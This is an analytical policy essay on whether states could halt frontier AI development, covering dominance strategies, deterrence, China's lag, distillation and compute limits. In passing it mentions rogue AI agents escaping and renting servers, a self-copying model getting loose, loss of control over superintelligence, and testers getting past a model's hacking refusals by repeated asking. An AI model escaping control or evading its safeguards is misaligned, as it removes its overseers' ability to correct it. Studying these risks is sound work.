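The United States could give itself every instrument on the list, subject to its courts and constitution. Its government has instead used some of its authority to try to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws. Two months later, the White House wrote to a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

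In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) attributes much of this reluctance to fear of foreign rivals. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". When President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in 2025, he called its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. Companies have encouraged this view. OpenAI told the government that state rules could undermine national security, and Anthropic warned that developers might have to move abroad if the United States did not meet their energy needs.

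China has also held back from regulating AI, though less. Its draft rules for generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before offering any service. The final version of July 2023 dropped that requirement but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content controls. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones. Abiri admits the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because its deliberations are secret. But the content controls show that the Chinese government can restrain its AI companies when it wants to, so its leniency elsewhere is a choice.

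Legislators have reasons besides fear of rivals to hold back from regulating AI. Industry groups complain about the cost of following fifty sets of state rules, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. National security is still an especially effective argument against regulation, because it makes a legislator who wants stricter rules seem willing to let a rival country win.

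Abiri replies that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow companies down, and if racing without safeguards makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so he doubts that a few months of extra speed matter much. He also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, and one review found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small.

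This is a good reply to people who oppose audits or incident reports, which cost a frontier company little compared with a training run. It is less convincing for a halt, because environmental standards changed which cars companies made without ordering them to stop production. A year's halt would also use up a lead of a few months. Abiri's evidence that leads are short suggests the halted companies might catch up later, but a government that believes AI will soon improve itself may not want to take that chance.

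A government could still halt the race among its own companies if it accepted this risk. Each company could stop without losing customers to the others, and Amodei's willingness to wait longer when rivals must also wait suggests that some might welcome the order. The government itself would remain in the position of Hobbes's gladiators, with no power above it to make other states stop. Its authority at home would help make its promise to halt credible to foreign rivals, who would have little reason to trust it if the government couldn't make its own companies comply.

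## Could a dominant state force the others to stop?

Hobbes's kings stay armed because nobody rules over them. One king might still grow strong enough to make the others obey without their consent. Some writers hope AI will give one country or alliance that kind of power. It would build superintelligence first, then use it to shut down dangerous projects everywhere else. For this to work, a lead in AI would have to turn into overwhelming military power, rivals would have to let that happen, and the leader would have to keep control of its own system.

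### The case for winning first

Much of the vocabulary for this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead that enables its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*). In his view, whether one project gains such a lead depends largely on how fast AI advances. If AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before a second gets close. If that takes decades, several projects are likely to get there together. A winner could form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making body at the top, which could end any race.

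In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggested that somebody may invent a technology so destructive and easy to use that civilisation could survive it only with far stronger policing and global governance. That possibility is a reason to want an authority over all states, though not necessarily one that a single state imposes.

In his 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes a national strategy in which the United States and its allies reach superintelligence with a lead of perhaps two years and use it to enforce safety norms on everyone else. Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer to stay out of its rivals' affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted its rules. He compares this to the nuclear bargain, backed by American military power,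 in which countries got help with peaceful uses of the technology in return for forgoing the bomb.

Aschenbrenner prefers dominance to a treaty because he thinks a treaty would be too easy to break. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly keeping a few more would have made little difference. In a world with no nuclear weapons, a state that secretly built ten could threaten every other state. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be fragile in the same way, because a state that secretly got a few months ahead might gain a decisive advantage.

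He now runs a hedge fund, and Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* describes the letter he sent its investors in November 2026. He expects Anthropic's model Claude to automate 95% of the company's research by November 2027. In the letter he also imagines rogue AI agents that escape, steal bitcoin and rent servers, so he still worries about control. Anthropic is among the fund's largest bets, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*, so he has a financial interest in fast progress.

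Dario Amodei proposed a milder version, which he called an entente, in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by scaling up quickly, securing the supply chain and keeping chips from its adversaries. In the passage quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, the coalition would use military superiority to pressure other countries and offer a share of AI's benefits to those that stop competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991". AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) explains this as a permanent version of the years after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no equal.

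Amodei has since emphasized limits more. The Decoder reports that in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asked democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. His September 2026 proposal still relies on a lead, but he would use part of that lead to work on safety and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

A state with a decisive advantage would easily meet three of the four conditions for an enforcer. It could find hidden projects, reach them, and threaten penalties that nobody could bear. It is less clear whether it would meet the fourth, which is that others can trust it to leave them alone if they obey.

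### Would a lead become military dominance?

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was twenty or thirty years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in a hundred hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists could produce a lead that large within a few years, and that it would be decisive even against nuclear weapons. He predicts that better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

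All of this assumes that AI will improve itself very quickly, and people who follow the field closely disagree about whether it will. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives a chance above 50%.

Even rapid improvement would not be enough for a state to dominate rivals that stayed close behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Rivals can also stay close by stealing models. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that AI companies were generally thought to reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, on which only the top level keeps out a determined major state.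 Drawing on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, they add that military strength depends heavily on having large numbers of the weapons that matter. Even with a very capable model, a state would need to build factories before it could produce a million drones.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on its armed forces and allies, and its forces depended on its population and economy. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which favours size, strength and skill.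 Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one.

To escape the auction, the leader in AI would need either a first strike that left its rival nothing to retaliate with or a nearly perfect defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival has 200 submarines, launchers and hidden weapons, and that an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying them all is only 13%. At 99.9% each, it rises to 82%, which still leaves nearly one chance in five that the rival can fire back. Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack, so he cannot see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds. A defence would also have to be almost perfect. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack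 on Israel in April 2024, when defenders stopped about 99% of some 300 missiles and drones. At the same rate, three out of 300 nuclear missiles would get through.

A threatened state would also try to make the attack harder to carry out. Fearon suggests decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, submarines in inland lakes such as Baikal, and small bombs that agents smuggle into the attacker's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. These measures might preserve deterrence, but few people would want to live in the world they created.

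Fearon admits he would have no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear force. He also accepts that a state able to break its rival's military communications while protecting its own might gain a large advantage in conventional warfare, at least in the short run. His disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore partly about timing. Aschenbrenner imagines a lead that opens faster than rivals can respond. Fearon expects them to respond, and he points out that the leader would also need factories, exercises and thousands of small decisions to turn even brilliant designs into usable weapons.

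Fearon has the stronger argument about a disarming strike, because a government would have to be almost certain of success before it risked its own cities, and AI seems poorly suited to providing that certainty. A state far ahead in AI could still probably make most countries close a data centre, since they have no nuclear weapons. But China, the rival nearest the frontier, does have them. It would be likely to give up frontier AI under threat only if it cared less about keeping it than the leading state cared about stopping it, and a government that expects superintelligence to decide its future will care very much.

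### Would rivals wait?

If Fearon is wrong and the advantage would be decisive, a rival that sees it coming has a reason to attack before it arrives. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell explains why two governments in this position may fight even though both can see a settlement that would leave them better off. After a large, rapid shift in power, the stronger side has no reason to keep the promises it made when it was weaker.

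In an invented example, two states are dividing something worth 100. Today each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 15 by fighting, so war now is worth 50 − 15 = 35 to each. Once the leader has superintelligence, the laggard's chance of winning falls to 5%. War would then be worth 5 − 15 = −10 to the laggard, so it would have to accept whatever the leader left it, even nothing. A permanent split of 60 for the leader and 40 for the laggard would be better for both than war today, but nothing would hold the leader to that split later. Unless the leader can hand over enough in advance, the laggard does better to attack now.

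The result changes if war is destructive enough. If nuclear retaliation raised each side's losses from war to 60, attacking today would be worth 50 − 60 = −10, and the laggard would wait even if it expected to end up with nothing. It might still attack if it found a way to do so with smaller losses.

Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection that includes Fearon's, writes that a state could hack a rival's AI project, sabotage its power supply, kill or intimidate its researchers, or strike a few buildings with missiles. He notes that threats to respond in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because if both sides' projects were destroyed, it would lose less than the leader. AI Frontiers likewise warns that Chinese leaders might think they could strike American data centres and chip factories without provoking full nuclear retaliation. Secrecy would offer little protection,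 because a large AI project uses a conspicuous amount of electricity and foreign agencies track where well-known researchers go.

China might still prefer to wait. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans reach AGI first, copy what they did, and put it to better use. It would then want spies inside American laboratories and would gain nothing by blowing the laboratories up. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control or exploit what an American company had built. Zachary Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues judged war unlikely in a 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't". That judgment is reasonable, since states have often watched a rival grow stronger without attacking it. But it is harder to defend if the winner of the race is expected to dominate, because the more certain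 that dominance is, the less a rival has to lose by striking.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the incentives for first strikes will at first be "tremendous", and that states will want to disable enemy computing clusters before anyone gains a permanent lead. His remedy is the deal that America would offer once its victory was clear. But by then the laggard's last chance to attack would be running out, and America would soon be free to break its promise of non-interference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war particularly plausible when a state cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI to dominate the others.

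### Would the leader keep control?

A state that lost control of its superintelligence could not use it to force other states to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how racing makes losing control more likely. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it, so they reach each level of capability having done less safety work.

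In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, says that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He estimates a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. He wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and methods from theft. He argues that if China stole the system partway through an intelligence explosion, the laboratories would lose the option of slowing down, even if they saw clear signs that their models were misbehaving.

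Aschenbrenner accepts that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, so he wants a two-year lead, long enough to allow a six-month pause at a critical moment. The American lead is now only a matter of months. Better security and export controls might lengthen it, though export controls have also fed Chinese suspicion. The call for a two-year lead leaves open what a government with a lead of only a few months should do.

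Katzke and Futerman point out that the speed that would create a decisive advantage also makes control hardest. It also gives rivals more reason to panic. Slower progress would ease both problems but let the rivals catch up. The plan works only if progress is too fast for China to follow but slow enough for American engineers to manage. Such a pace may exist, but nobody knows how to choose it in advance.

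### The atomic monopoly

The United States has been the only country with a revolutionary weapon once before, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. It first tried to use its lead to negotiate international control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity, and license and inspect the rest. Its inspectors would have free access to every member's territory. A country that made a bomb, or ran a dangerous plant without a licence, would face swift and certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones after the system was working.

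Within a week the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet government saw the proposed inspection as an intrusion on its sovereignty and refused to give up the veto in an organisation where it expected to lose most votes. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

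Each side had asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors, exposing potential targets for American bombers, while America still had its bombs. Gromyko's plan required America to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one.

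Some people wanted to use threats. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a danger. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later famous as a campaigner for nuclear disarmament, argued in the late 1940s that the West should press the Soviet Union to join an international government even at the risk of war, though he thought the Soviets would almost certainly agree. After years of denying this, he acknowledged it in a 1959 BBC interview, explaining that he had hoped the Russians would give way, but that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. The forum post *Please Don’t Win the AI Race* describes a future AI race in which Congress arrives at the same idea of giving China an ultimatum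 to halt development, followed by a nuclear first strike if it doesn't comply quickly.

President Truman never issued such an ultimatum, and one probably would not have worked. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, and it knew little about where Soviet atomic sites were. It could have destroyed some cities, but the Soviet army might have overrun much of western Europe in response. Washington would have had to threaten mass killing to stop laboratory research, when Americans wanted their soldiers home. Stalin evidently did not find the American nuclear monopoly very frightening, since he blockaded West Berlin in 1948 while it lasted.

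America's nuclear monopoly failed as a means of enforcement on almost every count. The United States was poor at detecting Soviet progress. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. The sites were hard to reach, and nobody could be sure that America would carry out its threat. Moscow also had little assurance that it would be safe if it complied. Spies had given Soviet scientists the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which their first device largely copied. The race that followed was far more dangerous than the monopoly had been. According to AI Frontiers, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

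Some differences between the two cases favour a dominant AI state. Unlike an atomic bomb, a superintelligence might design a better version of itself and find rivals' hidden projects, which would extend its owner's lead. Satellites can now photograph large data centres, whereas the American government had no satellites in 1946. If an AI monopoly lasted four years while the system kept improving, it could become far more useful than thirteen bombs.

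Other differences make the attempt harder than it was for Truman. The Soviet Union could not answer an atomic attack in kind until 1949, while China and Russia already have nuclear weapons. Ideas in AI also spread faster. Even with excellent spies, Soviet scientists needed four years to match the bomb, whereas DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning model after four months. And America built its bomb while the Soviet Union was an ally fighting Germany. Rivals would see a superintelligence project developing and would already have read about its purpose, so they would be tempted to attack before it gave any state a monopoly.

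### How the enforcer starts the race

A state that wants to stop all others from building superintelligence must build it first. To its rivals, the preparations look the same as those of a state that wants to rule the world. Beijing would see the same data centres, secrecy and military contracts in either case, and it could not rely on what Washington said about their purpose. Even if an American president intended only to shut down dangerous projects, the next one would inherit the means to do much more.

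The plan also makes winning the race more valuable, because every major power would rather decide who may build AI than take orders from the state that does. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a larger prize for winning makes a pause harder to agree on.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He reports that some people call it "hegemony" or "crush China" in private. Chinese officials are unlikely to describe it more favorably.

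A long RAND paper recommends that the United States preserve its "freedom of action" on an uncertain path to superintelligence, according to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026). The country would still seek an advantage, but it would also fund efforts to learn more about foreign AI projects and to develop technology that could verify an agreement. This would leave the government able to choose a treaty later. An open bid for dominance would make that much harder, because a treaty requires China to have some confidence in American restraint. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about how soon superintelligence might come, agreed in their conversation with Patel that people who expect to need a global treaty should stop antagonising China now.

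## Control when several states can reach the frontier

A state can use AI to dominate the others only if their AI stays well behind its own. In late 2026 China's best models are roughly half a year behind America's, and most of the Chinese companies that build them let anyone download the weights. The short lag also limits how long a government could hold back its own companies before a rival passed them.

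### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a follower's lag by finding when the leading models first matched its current performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, makes the comparison for hacking skills. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, gives a figure for the lag of China's best models across dozens of tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* added a newer estimate for hacking.

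| Source | Followers and skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models, general ability | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Tom's Hardware on Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models, length of tasks | 4.4 |
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | Chinese models, general ability | 6.5 |
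| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 7 |

The Chinese and open-weight groups largely overlap. The figures differ partly because the tests differ. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June, matched American models four months older on AISI's short hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

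The lag also changes over time. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its July result suggested that the gap was narrowing. By late November the trend seemed to have reversed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected a gap of up to nine months, because the US government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips and American companies had made their models harder to copy. No measurement has yet confirmed that projection.

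Comparing release dates probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds about two months to its estimate of the lead.

### The arithmetic of a lone pause

Suppose the United States stops training better models and China does not. If China is 6.5 months behind and keeps its pace, it draws level after 6.5 months, and a 12-month halt leaves it 5.5 months ahead. More generally, if the follower starts L months behind and advances at a fraction s of its former pace, its lead after a halt of H months is

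s × H − L.

With L at 6.5, the formula gives these results:

| Follower's pace during the halt | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | 0.5 months behind | 5.5 ahead | 17.5 ahead |
| **Half** | 3.5 behind | 0.5 behind | 5.5 ahead |
| **A quarter** | 5 behind | 3.5 behind | 0.5 behind |

ChinaTalk's two extra months would move every figure by two months in America's favour. The follower's pace matters more, and the published lags do not show it. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap, which researchers usually measure, is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. A pause depends on the forward-looking gap, which has to be forecast.

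Evidence is mixed on how quickly a follower would catch up with a leader that halted. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates continued, China would catch up sooner than its lag suggests. But Chinese developers have made this progress with American models to copy and American chips to train on, and a halt would change the supply of models and perhaps of chips.

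The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose estimate ChinaTalk explains, has tried to estimate how much time China gains by copying American models through distillation. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Past growth in capabilities with compute suggests this gap should put China about 13 months behind. The institute thinks distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. It had little evidence, but Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports a similar estimate from the analyst Saif Khan, who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

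Each step up in capability multiplies the compute required, so if a 16-fold difference in compute is worth 13 months, a fourfold difference is worth half that, or 6.5 months. This is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. By the same conversion, American laboratories that gave up half their compute would lose only about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk concludes that such a slowdown would use up part of the lead but probably not all.

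If American developers halted completely, Chinese developers would have no new American models to copy. On the institute's figures, Chinese developers would need about 13 months to catch up using their own compute, so a 12-month halt would leave them about a month behind instead of 5.5 months ahead. They could get close sooner by copying existing American models, but copying would not take them further. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming told his AI division not to distil other companies' models. One reported reason was that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake.

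The United States gets about 13 months whether or not American companies block distillation before a halt, so this advantage counts only once. If they do block it, China's lag will grow towards 13 months, but by then its developers will be progressing on their own, and a halt will not slow them any further.

Restrictions on chips could slow China more. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. But if American laboratories stopped training, they would need fewer chips, and chipmakers would have more reason to sell abroad. A government that halted its own companies would probably also have to enforce its export controls more strictly.

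American companies therefore look able to pause for six months without losing their lead under all of these assumptions, though only just if China keeps its full pace. They could pause for a year if China depends on American models as heavily as the institute estimates. Even if they fell behind, they might catch up after resuming because they would still have many more chips, unless self-improving AI had let China pull far ahead in the meantime.

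### What spreads and what does not

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists three ways for followers to close the gap: obtaining more compute, industrial espionage and distillation. A fourth is the publication of model weights, which nobody can undo. A company that sells access to a model can block a dangerous user or withdraw the model. AISI explains that publishing the weights permanently ends those options, because anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got around this by asking a few more times.

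Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, but the best open-weight models still need more hardware than most people have. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it uses at least 64 AI chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the best model overall. Publishing a model's weights therefore gives governments, companies and well-funded criminals nearly the best AI of a few months ago, while everyone else can run only weaker models.

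Methods spread more slowly than weights. Arbel and Tokson list channels for this spread, such as published papers and theft. ChinaTalk describes another, a market where leading laboratories pay a premium for new training datasets and exercises that suppliers sell more widely and cheaply months later.

Distillation works because a model's answers contain much of what its developer spent heavily to teach it. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it learned from 800,000 examples produced by the company's most powerful model. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

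Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect anyone who is harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around its defences. ChinaTalk explains that coding is especially hard to protect because customers need to see the code a model writes and many of the commands it issues. A Chinese laboratory can run the code, check whether it works and train on the results.

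Advanced chips are the hardest to copy. 80,000 Hours reports that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that make the most advanced ones, and that the Dutch and American governments block their sale to China. China also cannot make enough fast memory, and Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

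Chinese companies make up part of the difference by buying, smuggling and above all renting American chips. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They brought their training data in suitcases, with 15 hard drives in each. The chips stayed in Malaysia, but the engineers planned to fly home with the finished model, whose weights would fit in a suitcase.

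Governments can control chip rentals more easily than chip smuggling, because rented chips stay in a known building whose owner can turn a customer away. Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu postponed new models because it could not get enough chips after the United States tightened its rules on renting. Pressure on countries along smuggling routes can also work. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

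### Fifteen ways to lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decided to. Barnett has in mind a treaty that would ban training above a compute limit and keep large groups of chips in monitored data centres. The ban applies to training because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

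What the treaty has to prevent is a "catastrophically dangerous" model. Barnett uses the term for a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, or substantially help to build one that could, and for any model that someone could modify to do either. The fifteen pathways fall into four groups:

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chip production | Developers evade the monitoring of chips |
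| **The compute limit** | Algorithms become more efficient; new kinds of AI, or longer running times, make training compute matter less | Developers train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | |
| **Dangerous models** | Someone trains one; the weights get out; one that can run and copy itself gets out | | |
| **Politics** | | Society comes to depend on AI; more countries matter, or war breaks out | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody punishes violations |

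AI chips are still fairly easy to find because relatively few large data centres contain most of the world's AI computing power. Smuggling, ordinary sales to smaller countries, or governments stockpiling chips because they expect a ban could change that. If states stopped trusting the devices that monitor chips, they could still switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the benefits of existing AI as well.

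If developers spread training across many small sites, governments could lower the number of chips that anyone may own without inspection, but this would make the inspections more intrusive. They could also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so officials might keep track of them and interview them regularly. This monitoring would stop working if AI systems could do the research themselves.

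Once someone has trained a dangerous model, no one can reliably remove it. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and no developer can prove to another state that it has deleted them all. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers extreme measures, such as shutting down the internet or setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, against an AI that spreads by itself. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

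All five of the pathways that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or software. Inspectors can find and move chips, and politicians can change their minds, but nobody can make everyone forget an efficient method or prove that every copy of a set of weights has been deleted. A reversible step can also lead to an irreversible one. A government that refused inspections could later allow them, but it could not undo the training of a dangerous model that its refusal had made possible.

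These classifications are judgements, and Barnett offers no way to measure them. Barnett also admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and recommends acting early for that reason. This is a sensible argument for measures far less burdensome than a halt, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do. It is a weaker argument for halting now, because the same uncertainty means nobody can say how much time is left.

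### How efficiency erodes a compute limit

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls between 3 and 60 times a year. If it falls r times a year, the time it takes to fall from one amount to a smaller one is

years = log(old amount ÷ new amount) ÷ log(r).

A capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would then need 10^22 after:

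| Yearly fall in the requirement | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| **3 times** | 4.2 years |
| **10 times** | 2 years |
| **60 times** | 1.1 years |

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy 100 such chips for about 290 days, and a run of 10^22 FLOP would occupy one chip for the same time. Inspectors might find a hundred chips in one place, but they would have little hope of finding every chip that is used alone. A regulator can lower the compute limit as methods improve, but if methods became ten times more efficient each year, it would have to cut the limit tenfold every year, and each cut would affect more harmless research.

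Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, though it labels the figure speculative. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months later. Epoch's data put its training compute at about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eleventh as much, yet it came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index. A training limit of 10^25 FLOP would have stopped GPT-5 and allowed Kimi K2.5.

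Better methods may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, among other companies, of distillation, and a compute limit would not count the compute that went into the model being copied. If the leaders stopped, followers would have less to copy, and the limit might erode more slowly. The estimates of 3 to 60 times also come from years in which companies were racing and had more chips for experiments every year. A halt that restricted large experiments would probably slow the gains, but it would not end them. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research.

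### How numbers weaken compliance

Each additional state or company that can build a frontier model is one more party that has to comply with a halt. If each of n parties complies independently with probability 0.95, all of them comply with probability 0.95^n. This is 0.90 for two parties, 0.77 for five and 0.60 for ten. For ten parties to reach 0.90, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.99. The probability also falls the longer the halt has to last. If each party has a 0.95 probability of complying in any given year, the probability that two parties both comply for five years is 0.60.

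The odds that everyone refrains are much worse for published weights, which thousands of people may download. Even if each of 1,000 people with a copy of a dangerous model independently had a 99.9% chance of not using it, the chance that none of them used it would be only 37%. A halt therefore has to prevent the training or release of such a model, because not everyone with a copy can be relied on to refrain.

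Assuming that states comply independently may be too pessimistic, because small states often follow a powerful ally. If ten states belonged to two blocs, and the members of each bloc complied or broke the rules together, the chance that all ten complied would again be 0.90. Barnett thinks an agreement could work this way now, because the United States and China lead in AI and could each bring in their allies. This would become harder if more countries reached the frontier, or if fewer sided with either power.

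### Why joint control may still be possible

Far more people can run a recent model than can build the next one. American companies have built every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023, and their closest followers are Chinese. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, put the American share of global AI compute at about 74%. A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a small number of memory and equipment suppliers. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a halt and the suppliers' governments cooperated, together they would control most of what is needed to build a frontier model.

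Other competitors could not easily replace these resources. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Better methods help companies with few chips, but companies with many chips can use them too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of that year.

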